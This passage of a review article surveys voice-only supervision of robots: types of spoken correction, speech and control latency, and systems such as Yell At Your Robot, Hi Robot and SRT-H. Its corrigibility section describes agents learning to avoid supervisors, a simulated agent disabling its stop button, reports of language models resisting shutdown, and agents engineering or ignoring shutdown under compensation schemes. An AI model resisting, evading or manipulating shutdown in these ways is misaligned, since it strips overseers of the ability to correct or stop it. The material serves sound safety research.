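# Supervising robots by voice alone during time-critical physical tasks

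## When the supervisor can only speak

Supervising a robot by voice alone means being responsible for what it does while being able to influence it only by talking. A typical case is a robot arm on a wheelchair. The person in the chair, who has little use of their own arms, has asked for a hot drink, and the robot is carrying the cup toward their face but heading for the wrong spot. The person cannot push it away, so they say "no, not there". In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) built a voice interface for this kind of arm. They worry about the arm because it moves toward the user's body and the user often cannot physically intervene.

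The *supervisor* is the person responsible for the robot. A *correction* is anything the supervisor says during a task to change what the robot is doing. A *stop command* is a correction meant only to make the robot stop moving. The task is time-critical because the cup keeps moving while the supervisor talks.

### What a correction can ask for

Corrections differ in how much they leave the robot to work out.

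- *Stop.* The robot can comply without knowing anything about cups or mouths, although it still has to do something with whatever it is holding.
- *Adjust.* "A bit to the left" keeps the goal and changes the movement. Someone or something has to settle how far "a bit" is, and whose left the speaker means.
- *Redirect.* "The other cup" replaces the goal. If the gripper has already closed on the wrong cup, the robot must put that one down first.
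- *Forbid.* "Keep away from the cable" rules out certain movements, and goes on ruling them out after the present movement ends.
- *Inform.* "The lid is loose" contains no request at all. Slowing down and keeping the cup level would be a sensible response, but the robot has to derive that from the fact.

People mix these freely. Someone who says "No, not there" is forbidding a destination and probably asking for a halt, but hasn't said where to go instead. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Don't clean the bedroom yet—the baby is sleeping", which combines a prohibition with the reason for it. The robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a user who tells a table-clearing robot "that's not trash". Taken literally, this is only information, so the robot has to infer that "that" means the object in its gripper and that the object belongs somewhere other than the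 bin.

People who comment on a robot's error often say more than that something went wrong. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded how people reacted to robot errors in everyday use, and about two thirds of the 135 sentences they spoke about those errors gave further details. One person said "Oh no" and then added that the robot had dropped the coffee capsule.

Existing research covers the five kinds unevenly. Earlier dialogue studies, reviewed in *One Word, Different Action* (2026), separate corrections from refinements and interruptions. *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) sorts mid-task instruction changes into seven types, including a different object, a different destination and a different final state of the scene. All seven change the goal and are therefore redirections, so a robot could do well on all of them and still have no useful response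 to "the lid is loose".

### How words reach the motors

In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. A *language-conditioned policy* is a learned policy that also takes a verbal instruction. The large models that now dominate this work are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one of them, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, controlling an entire humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its successor in November. Xiao and Cossovich adapted a small VLA to their wheelchair arm with 50 demonstrations per task, in which a person steered the arm remotely.

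An instruction is one of several inputs to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, so a new instruction won't necessarily change the robot's movement. Whether it does depends on what the model learned in training.

Many robots split the work between two layers. A *high-level policy* picks the next short instruction, and a *low-level policy* turns that instruction into motion. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the upper layer a "high-level brain" that talks with people, plans the steps and hands motor execution to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The mobile robot in *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same two layers. A general-purpose vision-language model reads the scene and the conversation and writes a list of actions such as approach, present, wait or retreat, which a VLA carries out in order. When the user says something new,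 the vision-language model writes a new list that replaces whatever remained of the old one. In a robot like this, a correction usually goes to the upper layer first and reaches the low-level policy only through a new instruction.

The VLA in the lower layer rarely computes one movement at a time. It outputs an *action chunk*, a short run of future movements that the robot then carries out. *FutureRTC* (2026) explains that these models are too slow to compute every movement separately, and that chunks let a slow model drive a fast controller. But a robot in the middle of a long chunk responds poorly to anything new. Shorter chunks help, but the joins between them tend to make the motion jerky.

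### Where the time goes

Between the moment the cup goes astray and the moment it comes to rest, seven things have to happen, and each takes time.

Before speaking, the supervisor has to notice the error. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, people took an average of 18.8 seconds to react to an error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, so some responded far later than others. People who are watching for mistakes do better, though they hesitate too. In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people gave a robot instructions, watched it work and were asked to say "stop" if it went wrong. In one condition, the robot's screen eyes showed an image of whatever it was attending to, which revealed its next move. When the robot went for the wrong object, people said "stop" an average of 4.7 seconds after the action began with this display and 5.5 seconds without it. Both figures include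 time before any mistake was visible. Most people seemed to spot the robot looking at the wrong place and then waited for the arm to move before speaking. With a hot drink, that wait uses up the time available to stop the robot.

The supervisor then has to speak, which takes more time. Saying "stop" takes a fraction of a second, while "no, the other cup, behind the plate" takes two or three seconds. *Timing the Message* (2025) studies the same trade-off for messages from machines to people, where language can carry more information than an instant warning but uses up time that the listener may need.

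A robot supervised by voice alone has to detect when the supervisor has finished speaking. The usual method is to wait for a fixed stretch of silence, but people also pause in the middle of sentences. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, measured these pauses in Turkish video calls and found that the median pause inside a speaker's turn lasted half a second. To cut in on no more than 10% of such pauses, a system with a fixed timeout had to wait 1.38 seconds after every finished turn. Using a language model to judge whether the sentence sounded complete saved only about a tenth of a second. The pattern may differ in other languages and when people shout at robots, but the wait is hard to avoid. *RoboGesture* (2026), which studied a humanoid that gestures as it talks, found that the computing needed to finish processing an utterance averaged 0.157 seconds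 and that the silence threshold determined the actual delay.

A robot can listen for a fixed word instead of waiting for silence to tell when a command has ended. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) acts on an ordinary command only when the speaker ends it with "execute". "STOP" works immediately and stays in force until the speaker says "OKAY". Stop commands can be much faster than other corrections, in large part because a single fixed word needs no end-of-sentence detection.

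*Recognition*, the conversion of sound into text, is quick when it works. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, timed a standard speech recogniser at 217 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, after which the VLA took 108 milliseconds to produce its first action. They also built a version that feeds sound straight into the VLA, which cut the total from 324 to 109 milliseconds but lowered success on one set of simulated tasks from 95.6% to 89.2%, with synthetic voices giving the instructions.

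Robots work under worse conditions outside the laboratory. In *Casting Everything to Online API Services?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the microphones on NAO, a well-known humanoid, sit next to its cooling fans. They also warn that the delay in online speech recognition varies with the network. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) describes a session in which the speech service stalled for 35 seconds, probably because of a network error, and a robot that was only holding a conversation missed all five of the user's attempts to interrupt it.

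*Interpretation* turns the text into something the robot can act on, and the time it takes depends heavily on the design. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), a language model took about 2.4 to 4.2 seconds to interpret several of the commands. Newer models are faster, and Hansen and Xu report a time below one second for Gemini Robotics ER 2 on a video task. Some two-layer systems add a delay because they finish the current step before taking in a new instruction.

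The robot may also have to *finish the current chunk*. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, worked out what this costs. Let $L$ be the time the model needs to compute a new chunk and $E$ the time the robot spends carrying out each one before switching to the next. Suppose the robot computes the next chunk while it is still moving. News that arrives just before a computation starts has an effect after $L$. News that arrives just after one has started must wait for the next round, which makes $L + E$. Since the news can come at any moment, the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere in between:

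$$t_{\text{react}} \sim \mathcal{U}(L,\; L+E), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t_{\text{react}}] = L + \tfrac{1}{2}E.$$

If a robot makes 30 movements a second, carries out 15 of them per chunk and needs 0.1 seconds to compute, then $E$ is 0.5 seconds and the reaction takes between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, or 0.35 on average. Lu and colleagues were considering sudden events in the scene, but the same calculation applies to a new instruction that waits for the next computation. A designer can avoid most of the wait by discarding the rest of the chunk as soon as new words arrive, as Jiang and colleagues do in their benchmark.

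*Braking* comes last. The electronics add little delay, since *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 15 milliseconds between sending a command and seeing a real robot follow it. Speed, load and the object in the gripper matter more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, point out that a robot may drop what it is holding if it abandons its task. The robot in the study by Krüger and colleagues therefore put down any object before stopping, which is gentler but slower.

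Adding up the delays roughly, a spoken sentence needs more than four seconds after its last word to change the motion: 1.4 seconds of silence, 0.2 for recognition, 2.4 for interpretation and 0.35 for the chunk. A cup moving at 10 centimetres a second travels over 40 centimetres in that time. The figures come from different machines and nobody has measured them together, so the total could easily be off by a factor of two. By contrast, Xiao and Cossovich measured a median of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word "stop" to the arm's last movement, or about two centimetres of travel at the same speed.

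### A word, a button and a hand

An emergency button skips most of this chain because it has only one meaning and can cut the power directly. Someone still has to notice the problem, decide to stop the robot and press the button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes dancers working with robot arms while operators stood by with red buttons. One operator shut a robot down as it swung toward a dancer's legs, and afterwards said she had been unsure whether she had pressed the button properly. She had also worried about spoiling the session for a dancer who was enjoying it.

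Moving a robot's arm by hand conveys more information than pressing a button and is nearly as direct. Someone who takes hold of the gripper and moves it five centimetres to the left shows both direction and distance in one gesture, without ambiguity about whose left is meant. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) lists guiding the arm, demonstrating the movement and briefly taking remote control as alternatives to a spoken correction, and notes that speech introduces its own errors, both in recognising the words and in matching them to the right objects.

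A microphone also picks up speech that isn't meant for the robot. If a caregiver tells a wheelchair user to "stop worrying," the wheelchair could mistake this for a command to stop.

Even so, a supervisor can use speech to specify "the other cup" or to warn that the lid is loose or the drink is too hot, which a button or a push on the arm cannot convey. Speech is also the only channel for a supervisor who cannot reach the robot.

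### How much weight the words should have

The central question is how much weight the robot should give to what the supervisor says. The five main views are each based on a different fear.

Some people want robots to *follow the words*. They focus on training policies to carry out spoken corrections, because the failure they see is a robot that continues its old task as if nobody had spoken. Others worry about machines that resist or second-guess human control, so they want the robot to *obey at once*, before it has worked out whether the correction is wise. A third approach is for the robot to *treat the words as evidence* of what the supervisor wants and weigh them against everything else it can observe, so that it doesn't literally obey a command that was misspoken or misheard. A fourth is for the robot to *refuse when obeying is dangerous*, because the speaker may not have seen the harm,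 as when someone says "let go" while the cup is hanging over their own lap.

The remaining view, *keep stopping outside the model*, is mostly about engineering. Its supporters distrust the learned model, so they give the stop command a separate route to the motors that a fault in the model cannot block. This view is compatible with any of the other four, since a robot can halt on "stop" without using the model and still have to interpret "no, not there".

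## Follow the words: robots trained to act on spoken corrections

Someone who sees a friend pouring coffee slightly wide of the cup can say "left a bit", and the friend moves left. Some researchers want robots to respond to spoken corrections in the same way. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, called real-time interaction essential to joint tasks "where time is of the essence". It also criticised most interactive systems of the time for working only if users kept to tightly controlled behaviour.

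A supervisor who can only speak cannot correct a robot by taking over with a remote control or guiding its arm by hand. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* that these methods also require special equipment, skill or physical strength.

Corrections are more valuable in long tasks. A robot that packs a bag in ten stages and gets each stage right 95% of the time finishes the job only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem. A spoken correction that rescues one stage also rescues every stage that depends on it. The person watching can often give that correction in time, because many failures are visible before they happen. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot diving toward a glass bowl, where anyone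 watching can see the accident coming and knows how to prevent it.

On this view, the robot should also learn from what it hears, because a supervisor who has to say "left a bit" at every meal is doing a large part of the robot's job.

The systems that established this approach date from 2022 to 2024 and are no longer current, but later robots reuse their designs. These early systems differ mainly in where the supervisor's words enter the control system.

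### A correction as a new instruction

The most direct method is to treat a correction as a new instruction to a language-conditioned policy. *Interactive Language* (Lynch, Wahid and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot arm that pushes eight plastic blocks around a board. Five times a second, its policy takes recent camera images and the current instruction and outputs a small movement. When the person says something new, that becomes the current instruction and the next movement depends on it, so the robot needs no separate mechanism for corrections.

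To train it, operators drove four arms remotely for 2,700 hours, rearranging the blocks more or less as they liked. Annotators then watched the videos, marked where each recognisable behaviour began and ended, and wrote down a command that described it. This produced 299,000 short demonstrations labelled with 87,000 different phrasings. The policy $\pi_\theta$ learned to copy the operator's movement, given the images and the label:

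$$\min_\theta \sum_{(s,a,l)} \lVert a - \pi_\theta(s,l) \rVert_2^2.$$

Because the operators kept changing what they were doing, very different movements followed similar arrangements of blocks. A policy that ignored the words would have predicted those movements badly, which is probably a large part of why this policy responds to the words.

Lynch and colleagues estimated that the robot succeeds on 93.5% of the 87,000 instructions. They drew 20 at random and tried each ten times, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 97%. The 20 came from the same pool of phrasings that supplied the training data, so the estimate applies to familiar kinds of command and is weak evidence of how the robot would handle what a frightened person might shout.

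A second experiment is more relevant to supervision. People guided the arm through longer jobs, such as sorting the blocks by colour or arranging them into shapes. The robot reached the goal in 85% of runs when people could speak at any time, and in 25% when they had to fix the whole list of commands in advance. Both rates have wide error margins, but not wide enough to explain the gap. The people speaking live also gave more instructions, 15 on average against 6.5, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reacting from the benefit of saying more. Some of the live instructions were corrections, such as "move the block away from the edge".

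The setting was forgiving, though. The arm moved only in a flat plane, and it could usually push a misplaced block back, which isn't possible with spilled hot coffee.

The system that Cui and colleagues built, called LILAC, also accepts corrections in the middle of a task, and papers on spoken correction often cite it. But it isn't supervision by voice alone, because the user moves the arm with a joystick and the words only change what the joystick does. The gripper's movement $\hat{a}$ has six components, three for position and three for orientation, while the joystick supplies a vector $z$ with only two. A learned matrix $B$ connects them:

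$$\hat{a} = B(s, l)\, z.$$

"Tilt down a little bit" changes $B$, so that pushing the joystick left now tilts the gripper. If the user lets go of the joystick, $z$ is zero, and so is $\hat{a}$, regardless of what anyone says. A LILAC user can therefore stop the arm without speaking, which a voice-only supervisor cannot do.

Twelve people tried LILAC on desk tasks that included opening a drawer by its small knob and sliding a book into a shelf with a few millimetres to spare. They completed more tasks with LILAC than with the same kind of joystick control without corrections, or with a fully autonomous policy trained on the same demonstrations. The autonomous policy knocked over the cup needed to water a plant.

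Two of LILAC's weaknesses would also affect a voice-only robot. "Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because some users meant the direction from their own viewpoint and others from the robot's. LILAC also processes each utterance without reference to earlier ones, so it cannot interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that", which people say when a robot has just misunderstood them.

### A correction as a cost or a constraint

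A new instruction replaces the old one. That suits "the other cup" but not "keep away from the cable", which should leave the goal alone and go on applying afterwards. Another family of methods handles such corrections by changing how the robot scores its possible movements. Suppose a planner compares candidate paths $\xi$ and picks the cheapest. The correction adds a term to the cost:

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi}\,\bigl[\,C_{\text{task}}(\xi) + C_{\text{words}}(\xi)\,\bigr].$$

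If $C_{\text{words}}$ is high near the cable, the robot takes a detour and still arrives at the goal.

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma and colleagues, 2022) turned people's comments into cost functions that can be combined in this way. According to Cui and colleagues, people commented after the robot had finished an attempt, which is too late if the attempt does harm. Lynch and colleagues note that the method also assumes the robot already has a motion planner and a cost function for its task. A typical VLA has neither and produces movements without scoring alternatives, so there is no explicit cost function for the supervisor's words to change.

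Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, change a safety constraint instead. A vision-language model takes the user's words and the camera image and works out which region the robot must now avoid, for example a spill on the floor. A safety controller then calculates from which positions the robot can still stay out of it. Leaving aside outside disturbances, let $d(x)$ be the distance from position $x$ to the forbidden region, counted as negative inside it. The controller needs

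$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; d(x_t),$$

which is how close the robot would come to the region if it did everything it could to keep away. As $V(x)$ approaches zero, the controller has to override whatever the robot was doing, because soon no manoeuvre will be enough. Solving for $V$ from scratch takes a long time, so Santos and colleagues start from the previous solution and update it as the robot operates.

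The difference between a constraint and a cost matters for safety because a planner will accept a high cost if it saves enough elsewhere. It might still take a short cut past the cable, whereas a constraint would rule that path out however much it saved. But a constraint is a clumsy way to represent "a bit to the left", since the speaker wants a particular movement and hasn't ruled anything out.

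### From override to training data

A person can also supervise a robot by voice if the robot has two layers of control. The high-level policy steers the low-level policy with short instructions in words, so a person can give those instructions instead. The clearest example is *Yell At Your Robot*, which uses a two-armed robot. Every four seconds, its high-level policy picks an instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", based on the last few seconds of camera images. A correction goes through five steps.

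1. The supervisor says "stop", or "pardon" if they prefer to be polite, to interrupt the robot.
2. The supervisor says what to do instead, for example "move to the left". These words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction and go straight to the low-level policy.
3. The system stores the words together with what the cameras saw. It also keeps the two seconds before the interruption, since people take time to react.
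4. After a batch of such sessions, the researchers fine-tune the high-level policy on its original training data plus the stored corrections. They leave the low-level policy as it was.
5. The robot goes back to work, people correct it again, and the cycle repeats two or three times.

The second step fits in one formula. With $o_t$ for what the robot senses at time $t$, $l^{\text{user}}$ for the supervisor's words and $l^{\text{H}}$ for the high-level policy's choice, the low-level policy $\pi_L$ produces the action $a_t$ from

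$$\pi_{\text{deploy}}(a_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_L(a_t \mid o_t,\, l^{\text{user}}) & \text{if the supervisor intervenes,} \\ \pi_L(a_t \mid o_t,\, l^{\text{H}}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This works only if the low-level policy can already perform small corrective movements on request, so the team had to collect demonstrations of those too. Operators said each skill aloud before demonstrating it by remote control. They pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The second pedal let the team find and discard whatever came just before a correction, which was usually a mistake. A robot trained on all the data might have learned to make the mistake before correcting it.

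Shi and colleagues tested a robot on three jobs, with 20 trials of each. It had to pack a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small zip-top bag, scoop ingredients into a bag of trail mix, and scrub sticky gummy sweets off a plate. The tape holder fitted into the zip-top bag with about two millimetres of clearance. Without help, the robot put one item into the zip-top bag in 65% of trials, two in 20% and all three in none.

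Spoken corrections raised the success rates of individual stages by 25 to 50 percentage points in bag packing, 30 to 45 in the trail mix task and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. Some corrections came before the robot could make an irreversible error. For example, a person had the robot change the angle of the scoop before it could pour nuts onto the table.

After fine-tuning on the corrections, the robot kept most of the gain when it worked alone. Shi and colleagues report a success rate 20% higher than before. With 20 trials per condition, 20 points is four extra successes, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it appeared in all three jobs. The high-level policy had begun to issue corrections by itself. It commanded the gripper to open wider before a second attempt, or the arm to "wiggle" when something caught on the bag. The stored corrections contained only 4% to 11% as many examples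 as the original training set, and nobody had to take the controls to provide them.

Shi and colleagues treat a person who corrects the robot live as a nearly perfect high-level policy. Even so, performance with live corrections was "far from perfect" and not far above that of the fine-tuned robot working alone. They conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level policy, because the robot often received the right instruction but failed to carry it out. This limits how much a supervisor can help by voice when, for example, a cup is tipping over. The scores measure completed stages rather than how quickly the arms responded, so they don't show how long the robot takes to stop when told to.

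OLAF, which Liu, Chen and colleagues built a year earlier, uses corrections to retrain the motor policy, the layer that *Yell At Your Robot* left unchanged. The user presses a stop button and types what the robot should have done, so the experiments did not test spoken corrections or supervision without a physical control. OLAF assumes that the robot went wrong in the last second or two before the button press. A large language model receives the positions of the gripper and the objects, the user's comment and a list of simple movements, and picks the movement that best fits the comment. OLAF then rewrites the record of those last moments as if the robot had made that movement, and retrains the motor policy on the rewritten record.

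Liu and colleagues report an average gain in success rate of 17.8% from verbal corrections alone, and 20.0% overall. They ran the language model after the fact because it took one to five seconds to answer, while the motor policy took less than a tenth of a second. OLAF therefore helps only with later attempts, not the one in progress.

### Interjections that no one spoke

*Yell At Your Robot* could handle only the kinds of correction that its operators had recorded. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, addressed this with the table-clearing robot that has to understand "that's not trash". The supervisor's words go into the high-level policy rather than bypassing it. That policy is a vision-language model that turns the camera images and everything the user has asked for into a short command for the low-level policy, a VLA called π0. The high-level policy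 runs once a second, and immediately whenever the user speaks. It can also answer aloud.

The upper layer interprets what the supervisor says, so the supervisor can be much less explicit. When a user said "that's not trash" about a bowl in the robot's gripper, the robot put it back down.

Collecting thousands of such remarks from real users would have been slow, so Shi and colleagues generated them with a large vision-language model. They cut recorded demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds, such as picking up a piece of lettuce. They then gave the model the scene and the name of the skill, and prompted it to write what a user might have said just before. For the lettuce, it might produce "Can you add some lettuce for me?" They trained the high-level policy on these generated remarks to choose the skill that matched each one.

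The evaluation covered clearing tables, making sandwiches and fetching groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method and a scorer who didn't know which method was running. The main measure was instruction accuracy, the share of high-level commands that matched both the user's request and the scene. On average, Hi Robot beat a version that used GPT-4o as its upper layer by more than 40%. GPT-4o was a far larger model, but it lost track once the robot began handling objects, and at one point told the robot to "pick up bermuda triangle". A version of Hi Robot trained without the invented remarks ignored comments like "this is not trash" and added ingredients the user had ruled out.

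The VLA on its own did not react at all to comments made during the task. Training it on the same invented remarks helped somewhat, but it still tended to revert to clearing everything from the table. A VLA that follows instructions well at the start of a task can still respond poorly to corrections during it.

Shi and colleagues also had a human expert write the commands in place of the upper layer. The low-level policy then performed almost flawlessly, so they concluded that the remaining failures came more from reasoning than from movement. *Yell At Your Robot* had found the reverse. The low-level policy had improved a good deal in the year between the two papers, but the tasks also differed, and putting plates in a bin is easier than getting a tape holder through a gap with two millimetres to spare. The safest reading for a supervisor is that either layer can be the weak one, depending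 on how delicate the task is.

### Corrections in surgery

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-layer design to surgery. Lucy Shi, lead author on both *Yell At Your Robot* and *Hi Robot*, was on the team. The robot, a da Vinci machine that surgeons normally operate by hand, carried out the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal. In 17 steps, it placed clips on the two tubes leading from the gallbladder and then cut them. It completed the phase on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which had already been removed from the animals. People intervened only to change tools and load clips.

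With so many steps, the robot must be able to recover from small errors. A robot that got each step right 97% of the time and could never recover would finish all 17 in about 60% of procedures. SRT-H's upper layer therefore produces three outputs: the next task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two reaches the low-level policy. To provide training data for corrections, operators deliberately put the robot into bad positions, with a missed grasp or misaligned grippers, and then demonstrated how to recover.

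*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, reports that the upper layer ran every three seconds. That layer chose the right next step 97% of the time and was right about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction out of 18 kinds of movement only 70% of the time. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

Eight successes out of eight is encouraging, but the sample is small. A robot with a true success rate of 70% would succeed eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

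The project page for *SRT-H* presents spoken feedback as a simple way for people to intervene, with the hope that each intervention will also teach the system something. *SRT-H* compares the full system with a version that lacked "online language fine-tuning", the stage that resembles the correction cycle in *Yell At Your Robot*. But in the eight procedures behind the 100% figure, nobody corrected the robot, and the instructions that helped it recover from errors came from its own upper layer. The result is good evidence that corrections in words can get a surgical robot back on course, but the eight procedures did not test how well the robot follows a surgeon who interrupts it.

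Surgical robots have since operated on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned policy removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits, and in the fourth a joint-limit check halted the arm before the policy could act. The policy controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds per animal and used the electric cautery for three to five seconds in total. By the earlier rough estimate, a spoken sentence takes four seconds after its last word to change the motion, so a correction could arrive after the cautery had finished. At these speeds, a supervisor's corrections have to come before the dangerous step or be very short.

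### Live speech in 2026

Several 2026 robots, including Google DeepMind's and the mobile robot in *ExpressMM*, send speech to the upper layer, as Hi Robot does. Nan and colleagues instead fed the audio directly into the VLA. In all of these designs, the supervisor's words can reach the controller during a task, but a VLA that receives a new instruction halfway through a grasp may still finish the old one.

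In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) correct a computer program instead of a VLA. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a program for each task. When the robot fails, a person comments, for example "grasp the cup from the top", and the model rewrites the program. It also saves the lesson as a short rule or piece of code in a library, which it loads before every later task.

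After at most five rounds of comments from a human expert, the robot averaged 81% success over eight tasks, with ten trials of each. When another AI model wrote the comments instead, the average was 38%. Most of the gap came from the harder tasks. In one, the robot had to uncover a banana hidden under a cloth and put it on a plate. It succeeded in eight of ten trials with the expert's comments and in none with the AI model's.

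The library also reduced how often people had to correct the robot. Six people each taught it one task and then a similar one. With the lessons from the first task loaded, they needed 0.83 corrections per trial, compared with 4.67 when the library started empty.

These corrections come between attempts, so a supervisor can't use the system to save a cup that is already tipping. Chen and colleagues argue that VLAs have no mechanism for taking in a free-form correction during use. That is fair for the VLAs they tested, which ran without an upper layer. But one of them, π0, carried out live users' corrections in Hi Robot, where a layer above it interpreted them.

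### When the correction is wrong

The main objection to this work is that it usually assumes the correction is right. In *Yell At Your Robot*, the experimental condition with live human corrections is called "oracle", and the override formula does not check what the supervisor said. Hi Robot's training data has the same assumption built in. Each invented remark was written to fit something the robot had gone on to do, so following the remark was always correct. Hi Robot's scoring would also take marks off for instruction accuracy if a robot declined a foolish request.

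In one *Yell At Your Robot* experiment, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4V, a general-purpose vision-language model, give the robot instructions through the same channel a human supervisor would use. It told the robot to lower a gripper that was already touching the table, and to release a sponge that was still mostly outside the bag. Overall performance was poor. The low-level policy had learned to carry out instructions, and nothing in its training taught it to reject bad ones. A human who sees the scene from a bad angle can make the same mistakes. Lynch and colleagues include the speaker's view of the scene as a separate variable in their mathematics because it may differ substantially from the robot's, but the only input their policy receives from the speaker is the words.

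Defenders of the approach reasonably reply that the person is watching and can say "right" a moment later if "left" was wrong. That is enough for most mistakes on a tabletop, but the second correction comes too late when the first wrong movement does the damage. If the robot also learns from corrections, the mistake can affect its later behavior, and how much depends on the design. In *Yell At Your Robot*, a single bad correction joins thousands of other examples and probably changes little. OLAF rewrites part of the robot's history to agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' system, one mistaken comment can become a written rule that the robot loads before every later task, though a person can read and delete that rule.

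## Obey at once: the case for deference, and how to train for it

A robot that carries a hot drink toward the wrong spot has usually misjudged either the scene or the request. If it checks whether stopping makes sense before obeying the supervisor's "stop", it relies on the same faulty judgment that caused the problem. It judges the cup to be on course, so the command looks like a mistake. A robot that obeys only the corrections it agrees with will tend to reject the ones it needs most. People who want robots to obey at once conclude that a correction has to work whether or not the robot agrees with it.

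The theory behind this view comes from research on AI systems far more capable than a wheelchair arm. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, including attempts to switch it off. They consider an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score on some measure of success. On almost any measure, the agent scores higher if it keeps working than if someone stops it, so it has a reason to resist being stopped even if it doesn't fear death.

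Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Applied to a robot that listens for "stop", they come to this:

1. The robot stops when the supervisor says so.
2. It does nothing to prevent the command.
3. It does nothing to provoke the command.
4. Any other machine or program that it sets up obeys the command too.
5. Otherwise, it does its job as well as it can.

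An engineer can meet the first requirement in a simple robot with a few lines of code. The second is harder, because nobody can list all the ways a robot could avoid a command. Soares and colleagues argue against penalising each trick separately, since a capable agent would then search for tricks that the list left out. For instance, an engineer might forbid the robot to cover its microphone but not think to forbid it to drown out commands by running a noisy motor nearby.

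Another approach is to build a robot that is unsure what its supervisor wants and obeys commands because they are evidence of it. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the incentive to obey can vanish if the programmers make errors in the robot's model of what is valuable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the incentive also weakens when the agent is overconfident or the human behaves irrationally. Supporters of immediate obedience therefore look for a form of deference that holds even when the robot's model is wrong.

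### Learning to stay out of earshot

Ordinary reward training can teach a robot, by trial and error, to avoid being shut down, even if the robot never reasons about shutdown.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The short one leads past its supervisor. A delivery by that route earns 10 points, or 5 if the supervisor interrupts, which happens on 60% of trips. The average is

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 7.$$

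The other route runs through a back corridor where the robot can't hear anyone. It is longer, so a delivery earns only 8 points, but no one can tell the robot to stop. A robot that learns from its score will learn to take the corridor.

With an interruption rate of $p$, the short route past the supervisor yields an average reward of $10 - 5p$, which falls below 8 once $p$ exceeds 40%. A robot will therefore learn to avoid its supervisor only if it often needs correcting.

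Simulated agents learn this kind of avoidance. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent collected reward by standing on a particular square, and a human could press a button to move it off the square. When the human pressed the button during training, the agent learned to leave its square, walk to the button, disable it and walk back. The detour reduced its reward only slightly below the maximum. Language models can behave similarly without such training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which unfinished tasks led some frontier models to resist shutdown.

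The robots in the previous section that learned by copying demonstrations were not trained to maximize a score, so they had no incentive to avoid a supervisor. That incentive arises when engineers train a robot further with rewards while someone is supervising it.

### Compensating the robot for interruptions

One early remedy pays the robot for what an interruption costs it. Let $U_N$ be the score for the normal task and $U_S$ a score that rewards stopping. After choosing a first action $a$, such as a route, the robot receives

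$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody says stop,} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does,} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no stop}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{stop}, a].$$

On the short route, $f$ is $10 - 5 = 5$ points. The route is then worth 10 with or without an interruption, so the robot has no reason to prefer the corridor.

Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws in this method. One is that the compensation also covers any damage to the stop command itself, so the robot won't give up anything to keep that command working. They imagine an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If a version that ignored shutdown commands were even slightly more convenient, the agent would choose it. By the same logic, a robot supervised by voice would not spend one second repairing its microphone.

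The other flaw is that the robot behaves as if nobody will ever say stop, which can make it worthwhile to arrange for a stop whenever things go badly. In their example, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. It can build an arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. The agent's formula counts only the cases where the button hasn't been pressed. With the arm built, the coin shows heads in all of those cases, so the formula values the arm at 10 points. An agent that couldn't reach the button might do something destructive after bad luck so that a person would press it.

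### Leaving interruptions out of the lesson

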